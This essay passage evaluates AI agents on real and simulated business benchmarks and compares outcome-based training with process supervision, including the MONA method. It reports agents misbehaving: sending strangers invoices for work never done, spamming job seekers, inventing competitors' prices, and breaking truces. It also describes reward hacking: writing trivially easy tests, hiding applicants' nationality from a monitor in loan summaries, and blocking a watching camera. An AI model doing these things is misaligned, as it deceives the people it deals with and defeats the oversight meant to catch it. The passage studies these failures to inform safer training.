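Testing several models at once allows a comparison, if each gets enough attempts. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each of seven models $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but if a few recipients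 had paid before then, a ranking by revenue would have put Qwen on top.

The most recent test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on November 30, 2026. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
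|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130, $311 |

Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. New businesses usually lose money at the start, so a three-day test favors an agent that does little. Its lead over Fable could also easily be luck (p is about 0.24), since one business, which sold funeral programs, accounts for half of Fable's total loss. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 24 businesses per model. Astra's lead over Gemini is harder to explain by luck (p is about 0.02), though that p-value is not adjusted for comparing three pairs.

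The share of advertisement clicks that led to sales gives more data than profit does, because it is based on roughly 650 clicks instead of five profit figures. Fable's share was 1.7%, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The comparison still isn't quite fair if the 4% comes mostly from established businesses.

Live trading tests are just as hard to generalize from, as the gap between the six models' losses on Kalshi and Polymarket showed.

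### Simulated businesses

Researchers can simulate a year in much less time and repeat the test from the same starting point. *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a simulated vending machine business. Each task was easy, but agents often did worse as the run went on. In its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

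GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 had $10,937. The difference between the two Claude models is much smaller than the margin of error on either figure. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average.

An agent turned $500 into $15,515 in the simulation, while all 15 real businesses lost money. One reason for the difference is probably that the simulation supplies the customers. Its sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week, whereas the real businesses had to find people who wanted what they sold. A good simulated result is evidence that an agent can manage stock and suppliers for a long time, but not that it can find customers.

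The final balance also shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. *AutoVend* (2026) makes this point about final outcomes and cites newer tests that attribute gains and losses to particular actions.

### Making one long plan checkable

Most organizations can't run 24 copies of a plan, but they can make a single plan easier to check. Before it starts, the plan's author and a reviewer should agree on

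1. dated milestones, worded as carefully as any forecasting question,
2. a probability for each milestone, given what happened at the earlier ones,
3. the results that would lead them to abandon the plan, and
4. what they will compare the results with.

Suppose an AI system proposes that a bus company double service on 8 of its 16 routes, which the company picks at random. The goal is for ridership on those routes to grow 20 percentage points more than on the other eight by the end of 2028. The difference in growth is the plan's *lead*.

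| Date | Milestone | Probability | Abandon the plan if |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2027 | The company has hired 30 more drivers | 80% | It hasn't |
| December 31, 2027 | Lead of at least 8 points | 60% if it hired the drivers | The lead is below 4 points |
| December 31, 2028 | Lead of at least 20 points | 70% after a first-year lead of 8 or more, 30% after a lead of 4 to 8 | – |

The author also gives a 25% chance of a first-year lead between 4 and 8 points, which leaves 15% for a lead below 4. The chance that the company completes the plan and reaches the goal is therefore

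$$0.8 \times (0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3) \approx 0.40.$$

If the plan's summary promises a 60% chance of success, the reviewer has found a contradiction before spending anything.

The rule for abandoning the plan should follow from its costs. If the second year costs $2 million and reaching the goal is worth $8 million to the company, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 25%. The author puts that chance at 30% after a lead of 4 to 8 points and 5% after a smaller one, so it is sensible to stop if the lead is below 4 points. Agreeing on this rule in advance matters because, by the end of 2027, the people running the plan will have reasons to keep going.

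Suppose the company hires the drivers in time, and ridership on the eight routes grows by 9% in the first year. Ridership on the other routes grows by 6%, perhaps because gasoline has become more expensive. The eight routes lead by only 3 points, so the company abandons the plan. The author's Brier scores are 0.04 for the drivers, 0.36 for the first-year lead and 0.16 for the overall forecast of 40%, since an abandoned plan counts as a failure.

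The company might be making a mistake. If growth varies between routes with a standard deviation of 6 points, the measured lead has a standard error of 3 points. A plan with a true lead of 8 points would then have about a 9% chance of measuring below 4 and being stopped. Testing on more routes would reduce that risk.

Reviewers should also watch for milestones that are too easy. "The company holds a planning meeting" would earn the author an excellent score, but reviewers would learn nothing about the plan from it. In the example, the first-year result is informative because it moves the chance of success from about 50% to 70%, 30% or zero. But it is still a surrogate outcome, and an agent could reach it by giving away tickets, so the agreement should also specify the fares. Three milestones in one plan share many causes, so reviewers need many plans to compare two authors.

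### Should a planner's reward depend on results?

A developer could use results like these to train planners as well as to judge them. The argument for training on them is that people are poor at recognizing good plans in advance. The ratings that Si and colleagues studied barely predicted which ideas would do well. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A planner trained to win those players' approval would have learned not to make that move.

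Stuhlmüller and Byun make the opposite case in an essay for the research organization Ought (2022). They want developers to supervise the *process* by breaking a task into steps people understand and judging each step on its merits. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. Results arrive too late to be much use for policy and forecasts decades ahead. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect capable systems to find ways to score well without doing the task well, such as tampering with whatever measures the results.

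They concede that training a whole system on its final results can almost always improve any single measure of performance. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones, which now perform much worse by comparison.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a version of the process idea into a training method. (*MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action $i$ according to its own reward and all the later ones,

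$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA uses only

$$r_i + A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer expects to help.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small experiments:

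- **Writing code.** A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.
- **Judging loans.** A model summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly in this artificial data, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.
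- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched. The camera ended the game after one box. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two.

The loan experiment best supports Stuhlmüller and Byun, because the model found a strategy that its monitor couldn't detect. But the first two experiments involve only two steps each and the third takes place in a toy world, so all three are far simpler than a two-year business plan.

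Agents' bad behavior in business tests is easier to spot. In a competitive version of the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' prices when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The models knew they were in a simulation, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, although Qwen's false invoices went to real people. These cases show what agents do when told to maximize profit, but they don't show that training on profits caused the behavior, and people easily understood it afterwards.

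### What supervising the process costs

Farquhar and colleagues expect agents trained with MONA to earn less reward than ordinarily trained ones, almost by definition, and to struggle to find anything like AlphaGo's 37th move. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor. MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

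Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. In the original results for the box experiment, a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behavior. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most of that drop may come from shorter training, since Heath used 1,536 steps and the original used about a million.

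The business simulations may show the same trade-off. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier versions and made less money. The model also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs lists among its robot tests, so something other than better behavior may have lowered its profits.

Letting an overseer see results can bring the cheating back, even though it is an obvious way to improve the overseer. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary. A prediction market could fail in the same way even if traders saw no results, because those who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward and have no reason to report the trick.

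Developers have to choose between relying on an overseer, who may reject good plans, and rewarding results, which may encourage bad ones. For plans that take years, approval has the advantage of being available immediately. Results are still valuable for evaluation, since developers can measure them without using them as a reward.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a compromise in which a business adviser proposes only actions that look good to a human supervisor, and a model that predicts long-term results chooses among them. This could recover much of the lost performance if supervisors are as bad at ranking acceptable plans as the research-idea experiment suggests. It would not have prevented the discrimination in the loan experiment, because the slanted summaries passed the monitor and led to the best results.
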